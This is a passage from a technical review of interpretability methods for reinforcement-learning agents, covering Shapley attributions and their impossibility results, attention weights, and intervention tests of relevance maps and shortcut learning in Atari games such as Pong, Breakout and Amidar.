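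A different baseline can distinguish rules A and B. With the player at 28 and the flag at 10, rule A gives Shapley values of ½ for the player and −½ for the flag, while rule B gives 1 and 0. But a researcher who does not know the rules has no reason to choose that baseline, and a score of −½ does not show that the agent uses a distance. The new information comes from testing the policy at new positions, and the researcher could look directly at the policy's actions there. Averaging over many baselines tests more positions but still reduces the results to one number per object or pair.

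### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for single-feature scores. They considered a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how a small or moderate change in one feature affects the output, for example whether the output rises or falls.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the current output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both conditions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path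 from the baseline to the current input.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Object positions on an Atari screen are whole numbers, but they note that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values.

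Now suppose the user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that any decision based only on the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, which ignores the model altogether, already achieves ½ for both.

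Suppose the ball's height is the only feature. Let f be the Q-value of "up" as a function of that height, and let the baseline height be 0. When the ball is at height 50, a complete method must give it a score of f(50) − f(0). If f(0) = 0 and f(50) = 1, the score is 1, whether f is rising or falling at 50. Changing f(0) would change the score without changing f near 50. The score can therefore be positive even if raising the ball lowers the output, and it can be zero even if the output is sensitive to the ball's height.

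The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often trained networks cause such mistakes. To study this, Bilodeau and colleagues first took simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a. They proved that at x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time and compared the real changes in output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of these models was a reinforcement learning agent. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, so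 attributions for whole objects might do better.

The result has limits. All the methods work on linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem also does not directly cover Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap pair scores, because their accompanying single-feature scores do not add up to the total on their own. However, the player-and-flag example shows that pair scores can fail in a similar way.

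Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and a user wants to know whether a 5 percent change in a feature can shift the output by more than 1 percent. According to their formula, five randomly chosen test values give a 92 percent chance of detecting such a shift for one feature. For ten features that vary together, the model has to run about 20,000 times, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is therefore more practical for a few objects than for thousands of pixels.

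### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

To apply Shapley values to an agent, a researcher has to choose which output to divide among the features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) found that earlier studies had often chosen the value function, which can be misleading. In one of its examples, an agent on a small grid should always go north, so knowing its coordinates changes neither its actions nor the return it gets. Yet in one square, the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5 because it reveals that the goal is farther away than average. The score is the difference between the expected return in that square, 8, and the average over the grid, 8.5.

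The team's framework is called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. The 2025 version has separate scores for three things:

- Behaviour is the probability that the agent chooses a given action.
- The outcome is the return the agent would actually receive if it had to act in this state without knowing some of the features.
- A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by an observer.

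Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. In this example, the arrow and the distance always receive the same score:

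| Score for each of the two features | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects where the vehicle turns but not how well it does. At the second, the vehicle earns 9 points if it can read the sign and an average of 4 if it has to guess, and the two features share the 5-point difference.

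The opposite can happen in Tic-Tac-Toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every state has an expected return of zero and all the prediction scores are zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the outcome scores are highest for the two squares the opponent has marked, since the agent would fail to block the line if it did not know about them.

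In the road example, the arrow and the distance get equal scores even though the vehicle uses only the arrow. SVERL normally handles an unknown feature by averaging over the states the agent visits that match the known features. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. The score measures how much information a feature carries about the action, which can differ from how much the policy uses that feature. The same ambiguity arises when two objects in a game move together, as the ball and the enemy paddle do in Pong.

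An alternative is to fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. This gives the arrow ½ and the distance 0, which matches what the vehicle uses. But it requires testing the policy on signs that never occur on the route, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Such off-distribution inputs are also a problem for masking methods, and Beechey and colleagues prefer the usual version because it avoids them. The usual version can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores, so it lacks the linearity property in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. A user who wants to know what the policy relies on could still draw the wrong conclusion from its scores.

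Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because each of n features can be known or unknown, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. The team's largest exact calculation was for Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, a faster method for larger problems. To explain behaviour, it trains one network to predict the policy's action probabilities when some features are unknown. It trains a second network to output all the Shapley values at once. For each set of features, the sum of the second network's scores is compared with the change in action probability that the first network gives for that set, and training minimises a weighted average of the differences over sets. A final correction makes the scores of all the features add up exactly to the total change.

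Beechey and Şimşek tested this on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code. In a version with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, training still converged, and the network that outputs the scores needed between 710,000 and 790,000 updates regardless of size. No exact values are available for those versions, so a low training error shows only that the scores match the prediction network, which may itself be wrong. In the small game, replacing the prediction network with randomly sampled states halved the training time and removed this source of error. All of these agents received short lists of symbols, so the results do not show how well the method would work on Atari images.

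### Rankings that change with the training run

Correlated features cause another difficulty, even when every score is correct for its own model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.

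If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on one of them, and another run may produce an equally good model that relies more on the other. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't also be stable across runs. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

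They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. For two interchangeable features, the order can flip in half of all retraining runs. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the data don't determine the order.

Their work concerns supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and the overall importance of features rather than single decisions. It does not rule out a faithful ranking for one trained policy. But if their result also holds for agents, two Pong agents with equal game scores could rely on different objects, and an explanation of one would not describe what agents in general learn from the game. Averaging over many agents would not explain a decision made by any one of them.

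### Attention weights between objects

Some networks calculate a number for every pair of objects as part of choosing an action. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built agents around self-attention, a mechanism that lets each entity in a scene take in information from the others. In its standard form, the network computes three lists of numbers for every entity i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a content vector cᵢ. The attention weight from entity i to entity j is

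wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all entities m. The weights from one entity add up to 1. The network then updates entity i with the weighted sum of all the content vectors, Σ wᵢⱼcⱼ, and can repeat the whole process several times.

Zambaldi and colleagues report that their agent learned faster than the baselines in Box-World, a navigation and planning task, and handled scenes more complex than those in training. Their agents also beat a human grandmaster's scores on four of six small tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II. They describe the Box-World solutions as interpretable. The results are good evidence that comparing entities helps an agent learn, but they don't establish that an attention weight shows how much the agent uses a pair of objects.

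A high attention weight can have little effect. Suppose the player gives the flag a weight of 0.9 and an enemy a weight of 0.1, and each content vector is a single number, 0.1 for the flag and 5 for the enemy. The flag then adds 0.09 to the player's new description and the enemy adds 0.5. Later layers may also discard part of attention's output.

Attention weights also do not identify the relation. An agent that follows rule A and an agent that follows rule B both need the positions of the flag and the player, so both could give the flag a weight of 0.9. The network might compute the distance when it compares queries with keys, or only in a later layer. To find out, a researcher could move the objects and track both the weights and the actions, or change a weight while the network runs and see whether the agent acts differently.

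It can also be unclear which objects a weight connects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 survey with the same title as the textbook mentioned earlier, notes that the entities in this system are feature vectors that a convolutional network computes from pixels. One vector may cover parts of two objects, and a large object may span several vectors, so a line drawn between two places in the image does not necessarily represent a relation between two objects.

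### "Which" and "how"

Defenders of attribution can reply that critics expect too much of it. Beechey and colleagues state that Shapley values measure contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider attributions useful even though these reveal nothing about a network's logic beyond the importance of its features. On this view, scores should show which features matter, and other methods should show how the policy combines them.

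Knowing which features matter can give a starting point to someone who has no idea what an agent relies on. In one Minesweeper state, SVERL gives its highest behaviour score to one of the 16 squares, and the number on that square is the only clue that fixes the position of the second mine. The score does not show how the agent combines that number with its neighbours to locate the mine.

This reply is reasonable, but the choice of method affects even which features appear to matter. Under the OR rule, removing one cue at a time suggests that neither matters, while Shapley values give each half the credit. In the road example, whether the distance matters depends on how the researcher fills in unknown features. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to the simpler question of whether the output responds to a feature at all.

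People also tend to read more into scores than they contain. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues acknowledged that they had accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi game in an earlier paper. They had still interpreted the swapped scores, by focusing on some combinations of features and overlooking others.

In their later work, they treat such interpretations as hypotheses. In another Minesweeper state, unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome scores, which might mean that information about these squares makes the agent more likely to open them. The team also computed scores for the probability of opening each square, and these supported this interpretation. They point out that the original scores had not guaranteed it.

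Scores are most useful when an experiment follows. For the agent with the player and the flag, the scores correctly direct the researcher's attention to both objects. The researcher can then move both 20 pixels to the right to find out which rule the agent follows.

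## What happened when readings of relevance maps were tested?

When a relevance map highlights the ball and the paddle, people tend to conclude that the agent is tracking the ball. An experimenter can test this by moving the ball. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers had rarely run such tests, and tested three explanations of their own agents' behaviour. Later experiments with altered versions of Pong and other Atari games showed that agents with high scores can fail after changes that hardly affect human players.

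### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers that cited work on gradient maps, blur-based maps, object masking or maps made from attention weights. Eleven of them used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and made a total of 46 claims, all about Atari games.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
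| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur-based | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treated the bright areas as the things the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing with them. In the racing game Enduro, relevance moved from the cars to the mileage board shortly before the agent reached its target, so one paper claimed that the agent "celebrates in advance." Another paper claimed that the agent in the submarine game Seaquest had misunderstood a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this "misunderstanding."

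Researchers tested three of the claims with experiments. One team suspected that its Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so it placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route. The agent went past without eating it. The same team turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. Another team suspected that its Seaquest agent did not understand the need to surface for air. It ran more games and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation.

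All three experiments supported the original claim. The survey therefore shows that researchers seldom tested their explanations, but not that the other 43 claims were wrong.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{objects or other concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

Something is "salient" if the map gives it a high score. The claim about the diver could be restated as "divers are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to treat divers as enemies, resulting in shots at divers as often as at enemies". Counting the shots at divers and at enemies would then test this claim.

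### Changing the picture or changing the game

A game program stores a state, which includes the positions of all the objects, and draws each picture from it. Blurring and masking alter the picture after the program has drawn it, so they may produce an image that no state could. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state and let the program draw the new picture. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set every part of the state.

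They sort interventions by what changes along with the pixels:

| Class | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player to a new place |

A fat-hand intervention, a term from research on causal inference, is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes others that matter. An intervention's class depends on the question the researcher is asking. In the earlier example of a player and a flag, moving both 20 pixels to the right changes their positions but not the distance between them. This is a semantics-preserving intervention for someone studying distance, but not for someone studying where the player is on the screen.

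Most methods for making relevance maps distort pixels. Atrey and colleagues argue that such distortions are poorly suited to claims about concepts such as "aiming", because changing pixels need not change the concept. Their own tests rely on the fact that a trained network's weights are fixed. They reason that if a region scores highly because the network has learned a concept, the score should stay about the same as long as the concept is present in the scene.

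Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two games with A2C, a method in which the network outputs both action probabilities and a state value. For every altered state, they made gradient, blur-based and object-masking maps. The agents had no memory beyond the frames they received. The researchers warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with memory, such as those Greydanus and colleagues studied.

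### A tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Once there is a tunnel through the wall, the ball can pass through it and destroy many bricks from above. A popular explanation of how skilled agents play is that they learn to dig these tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues found a frame in which the blur-based map strongly highlighted a tunnel, and stated the explanation in their template: bricks are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

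The team first mirrored the bricks, which put the same tunnel on the other side of the screen. The pattern of relevance did not move with it. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well, so that all the objects kept their relative positions, did not restore the pattern. They then slid the bricks sideways in steps. Relevance at the tunnel weakened as it moved left and grew as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and relevance there still depended on the tunnel's location.

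This is good evidence against the idea that the network responds to tunnels in general. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each location, so the network need not treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right. But the team measured relevance, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

### The score display in Amidar

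Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The maps usually highlighted the player, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could have learned to use the score as a kind of clock that tells it how far along its route it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

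- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples of each change for 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. But the relevance of the score display over time stayed close to what it was in the normal game. Someone who saw only the maps could not have distinguished agents that were playing well from those about to die.

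The team also correlated the change in reward with the change in relevance. For object masking, the four coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The team wrote that all but one were insignificant, but the paper's table shows that three are statistically significant and only the one for the fixed score is not. The p-values are also consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although successive moments of a game are not. The correlations are weak in any case. The largest for any type of map, 0.29 for gradient maps, would account for only about 8 percent of the variation. Early deaths may have produced part of that correlation, because the team set relevance to zero and froze the reward after a death.

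This experiment partly supports the maps. Changing the displayed score changed how the agent played, so the maps correctly marked the display as something the policy responds to, but they did not show what the policy does with it. The drop in reward also does not prove that the agent uses the score to navigate, since a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in a normal game and could disturb the network for other reasons.

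### Enemies near and far

When Atrey and colleagues watched Amidar, enemies seemed to become more relevant as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies so it could avoid them. The team recorded the distance and relevance of all five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured relevance again. The table gives the correlations between distance and relevance, where a negative number means that closer enemies were more relevant.

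| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur-based map, normal play | Blur-based map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint. The p-value printed beside it is 0.35, which with 1,000 frames corresponds to a correlation of about −0.030.

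With object masking, there was no consistent pattern between an enemy's distance and its relevance even in normal play, so the impression was mostly an illusion. Atrey and colleagues point out that simple counting can sometimes refute an explanation without an intervention. In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were somewhat more relevant when they were close in normal play. When the team moved the enemies, this relationship disappeared for four of them and remained only weakly for the first. Something else that varies with distance in normal play, such as where on the board the encounters happen, may have caused the original pattern.

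The interventions are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The team moved only enemies that were salient at the time, and the published p-values imply about 110 to 150 trials for each enemy except the first, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. As in Breakout, the experiment also tests the map rather than the behaviour. The agent may avoid nearby enemies well even if their relevance does not rise as they approach.

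Atrey and colleagues conclude that relevance maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but cannot establish an explanation on their own. They tested a few hypotheses about A2C agents in two games, so their results show that plausible readings can fail, but not how often.

### Pong without a visible enemy

Delfosse and colleagues found that a plausible reading of relevance maps in Pong was wrong in a way that affected the score. They trained convolutional agents on four stacked frames, and the agents' relevance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This suggested that the agents took account of every moving object, as a human player would.

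A second agent, with a policy people can read (described in the next section), led the team to suspect that the cue was the enemy paddle, which follows the ball with a small delay. The team let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996. The paddle's height therefore predicts the ball's height almost exactly. The ball's image also flickers, which may make the paddle the more dependable cue.

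The team then made the enemy invisible, though it kept playing and nothing else about the game changed. The convolutional agents, which had averaged 16.4 points on the original game, fell to the level of random play, where an agent loses by about 20 points. The scores of agents trained with deep Q-learning dropped similarly. The task was still possible, since an agent trained without access to the enemy's position could play both versions.

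Delfosse and colleagues conclude that these agents had relied on the enemy paddle, and they question whether the maps are faithful given these results. But performance in this test could also collapse because frames without an enemy paddle are off-distribution, as masked frames are. Every training frame contained an enemy paddle, so the network may respond badly to a frame without one, whatever cue it normally uses.

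### An enemy that stands still

A second variant, LazyEnemy, leaves everything in the picture. The enemy moves normally while the ball is travelling towards it, but after returning the ball it stands still until the agent hits the ball back. As Delfosse and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper *HackAtari*, they compared the ball's position at successive steps and, whenever the ball was heading for the agent, reset the enemy's vertical position in memory to its position when it hit the ball.

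Agents trained on the original Pong with PPO, a common algorithm, scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy itself scored 18.1, so the variant is no harder to learn. Human players averaged −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the variant. They played the original much worse than the agents did, but the change did not lower their scores.

Blüml and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with six learning algorithms and longer training. The figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

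| Algorithm | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The first four algorithms are versions of deep Q-learning. Five of the six algorithms produced agents that lost heavily once the enemy stopped following the ball. The score of IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, hardly dropped, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So agents that learn from pixels can play Pong without depending on the enemy's movement. The difference might come from IMPALA's larger network or from its training method. The PPO results don't settle this, because the paper describes the PPO agents' network as the standard one in one place and as similar to IMPALA's in another.

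LazyEnemy is better evidence than the invisible enemy because both paddles and the ball remain visible with their usual shapes and colours, so a missing object can't explain the drop. But the combination of positions is still unusual. In normal play, the enemy is almost always near the ball's height, while in LazyEnemy it can be far from that height as the ball approaches the agent. A policy that used both the ball and the enemy as cues, or one that was disturbed by a motionless enemy, could also fail.

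For most of the pixel-based agents, the experiments establish that good play depends on the enemy's normal behaviour. Blüml and colleagues write that the agent uses the enemy paddle to estimate the ball's height, but it remains an inference that the policy follows the enemy instead of the ball. If a policy simply copied the enemy's height, then as the ball approached, its paddle would go to the height at which the enemy had hit the ball and would miss most shots played at an angle. This fits the low scores, but the scores do not show where the paddle went. An experiment that moves the ball and the enemy independently, described in a later section, would test the inference more directly.

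It is also uncertain whether the maps were unfaithful. They highlighted the enemy paddle, which the agents evidently depended on. They also highlighted the ball, but an agent that takes its target height from the enemy paddle might still need the ball to time its movements. Since the same map fits both this shortcut and a policy of following the ball, it is safer to criticize the maps for being unable to reveal the shortcut.

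### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to 17 games. An agent may do badly on a harder version of a game simply because it is harder, so they looked for simplifications, which they define as changes that do not reduce human performance. In one version of Freeway, for instance, all the cars stand still, so the chicken can cross the road safely. The paper reports testing 30 variations in one place and 32 in another, and its appendix lists 32.

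To compare scores across games, they measure how far an agent is above random play in each version:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the agent's score on the original game and R is the score of random play, while M′ and R′ are the same scores on the variation. A value of −100 percent means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. In Pong, where random play scores about −20, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of about −87 percent. IMPALA's change is about −10 percent.

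For the human comparison, people recruited online practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The number of participants is 128 in the paper's description of the method and 134 in its results. Each game had at least eight players, which is consistent with either number. Human scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. The variations of these last two games are not simplifications by the study's definition, although the agents' scores fell further than people's on Ms. Pac-Man.

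Every type of agent lost performance over the full set of variations. Even IMPALA, which stayed above the expert human level on average, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Some of the variations were very small. When the shields in Space Invaders moved three pixels to the right, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, though PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158. When the cars in Freeway were stationary, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

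The study also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. These agents coped better when only colours changed, but they could still learn a rule that works only in the original game. In Boxing, painting the player red reduced a pixel-based PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while two agents whose input had the background removed went from 94 and 96 to 80 and 96. But when the two boxers swapped starting positions, these two agents fell to −53 and −65, while the pixel-based agent still scored 57. The relation-based agents had the smallest overall loss of any type, 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games.

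Blüml and colleagues' claim that the losses prove agents consistently learn shortcuts is too strong for some of the games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her child, but she earns more points by punching monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, the scores of all six pixel-based algorithms fell from the thousands to below 100. These agents had learned to earn points in a way the reward encouraged, which is different from misreading a cue. In the 2024 study, even PPO agents trained on the version without dangers scored 0, apparently because they never discovered the climb. In Pong, the successful training on LazyEnemy rules out this explanation.

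The comparison with people is also uneven, because the agents' weights were fixed while people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation. People also played the variation last, when they had more practice and were perhaps more tired. The study supports the claim that a high score is poor evidence of a general understanding of the game. It provides less evidence about relevance maps, because it did not test whether maps could have predicted which variations an agent would fail.

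### Tracking relevance through training

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They add up relevance by object and combine the totals with behavioural tests. They call an object's relevance the agent's "attention" to it, although their networks have no attention mechanism.

Their measure uses the last hidden layer of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation first gives each hidden unit k a relevance Rₖ for the output. The team keeps the units that together account for 90 percent of the total and propagates each one back to the pixels. They then add up the relevance that falls on each object o:

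h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾

where Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of unit k's relevance that falls on the object. If one unit has 0.6 of the relevance and places half of it on the bricks, while another has 0.3 and places a fifth of it there, the bricks receive 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. The values for all the objects form the agent's attention profile.

The team computes the profile repeatedly during training, always on the same 50 labelled frames. Large or brightly coloured objects may attract relevance whatever the agent has learned, but because the frames stay the same, any change in the profile must come from changes in the weights. This makes comparisons over time more trustworthy, though any single profile may still be inaccurate.

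Ten agents were trained in Breakout with each of four algorithms. Early in training, before the game scores improved, relevance shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose again to about 60 percent for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20 percent for A2C and PPO.

This suggested a testable prediction. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control shows that the effect depended on which pixels changed, which makes the result stronger than a map alone.

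The team traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. With larger buffers, relevance on the bricks rose from about 25 to 60 percent, and DQN agents became more sensitive to the bricks' colour. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and these results are averages over only three agents per setting.

Other DQN agents do not necessarily share this weakness. When Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks red, their DQN agents' score rose from 123 to 144, although i-DQN's fell from 259 to 103. The two studies used different implementations and training, and they may also have changed the colours differently. A profile of the agents measured in one study may not describe other agents trained with an algorithm of the same name.

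The profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A statistic that is 0 when groups overlap completely and 1 when they are fully separate ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games. Each p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. The main Breakout findings also appeared with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a blur-based method. In a custom version of Pong, however, these three methods placed more than 60 percent of their relevance on the background, which the object totals leave out.

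Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which received camera images and proprioception (information about its own joints and muscles). In one task, the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Relevance moved from proprioception to vision as the reward came to depend on where the car was. In another task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Proprioception stayed more relevant than vision in this task, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agent could remember where they were.

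The team trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. The buttons received significantly more relevance in the second group's maps (p = 0.009). This fits the idea that the first group had relied on remembered positions, but the second group had barely learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the first. The difference in relevance could partly reflect poor learning. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones.

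In the custom Pong game, the team controlled both the rewards and the picture. One version had a single ball. Another added a second ball that earned nothing. In a third, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. The maps showed most relevance on the first ball when the second was worthless, and on the second when it earned points. The team then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. When the second ball was worthless, the maps still showed some relevance on it, and agents sometimes went after it. Their scores alone would not have revealed this wasted effort.

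In the same game, the programmed opponent always places its paddle at the height of the first ball. An agent could therefore learn to follow either the ball or the opponent, as in the original Pong. If both receive some of the relevance, the totals cannot show which strategy the agent uses.

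## What does a policy built from explicit relations reveal?

Researchers can give a policy a list of named quantities, such as the vertical distance from paddle to ball, and make it choose actions through rules that people can read. Such a policy can show which relation led to an action, whereas with relevance maps researchers have to infer how the network combines positions. But somebody has to supply the list, and some of the best-scoring systems add a neural network that people can't read. Most of this work, including some of the criticism, comes from one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

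### From a frame to an action

The readable agent that exposed the shortcut in Pong is a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all information has to pass through quantities that people have named. Researchers first used the idea for image classification, where one part of the model predicts attributes such as an object's colour and another part predicts the label from those attributes alone. Delfosse and colleagues added a second bottleneck for relations, so their agents choose an action in three steps:

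- The object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames, with each one's class, present and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list from the console's memory.
- Fixed functions compute relations from the list. They include the signed distance between two objects along each axis, the straight-line distance, speed, velocity and the midpoint between two objects. Simple properties, such as the height of a paddle, can also pass through unchanged.
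- The action selector picks an action from the resulting numbers.

The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO for 20 million frames. An algorithm called VIPER then copies its behaviour into a decision tree. At each node, the tree compares one number with a threshold and follows one of two branches, until it reaches an action.

In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. In one state, the tree chooses "right" because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Presumably a positive distance means the flag is to the skier's right, so the skier has to move right to get between the flags. Like rule A in the earlier player-and-flag example, this test compares a distance with a threshold, so we can use it to predict what the tree does in other states. If the distance shrinks to 14 pixels,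 the tree takes a different branch.

In Pong, the tree's path for one state depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which made the team suspect that the policy relied on the enemy paddle.

### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel-based PPO agents, using three training runs for each. In the guided versions of SCoBots, a person removed concepts that seemed unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

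| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel-based PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
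| Tennis | 2 | 0 | −1 | −8 |

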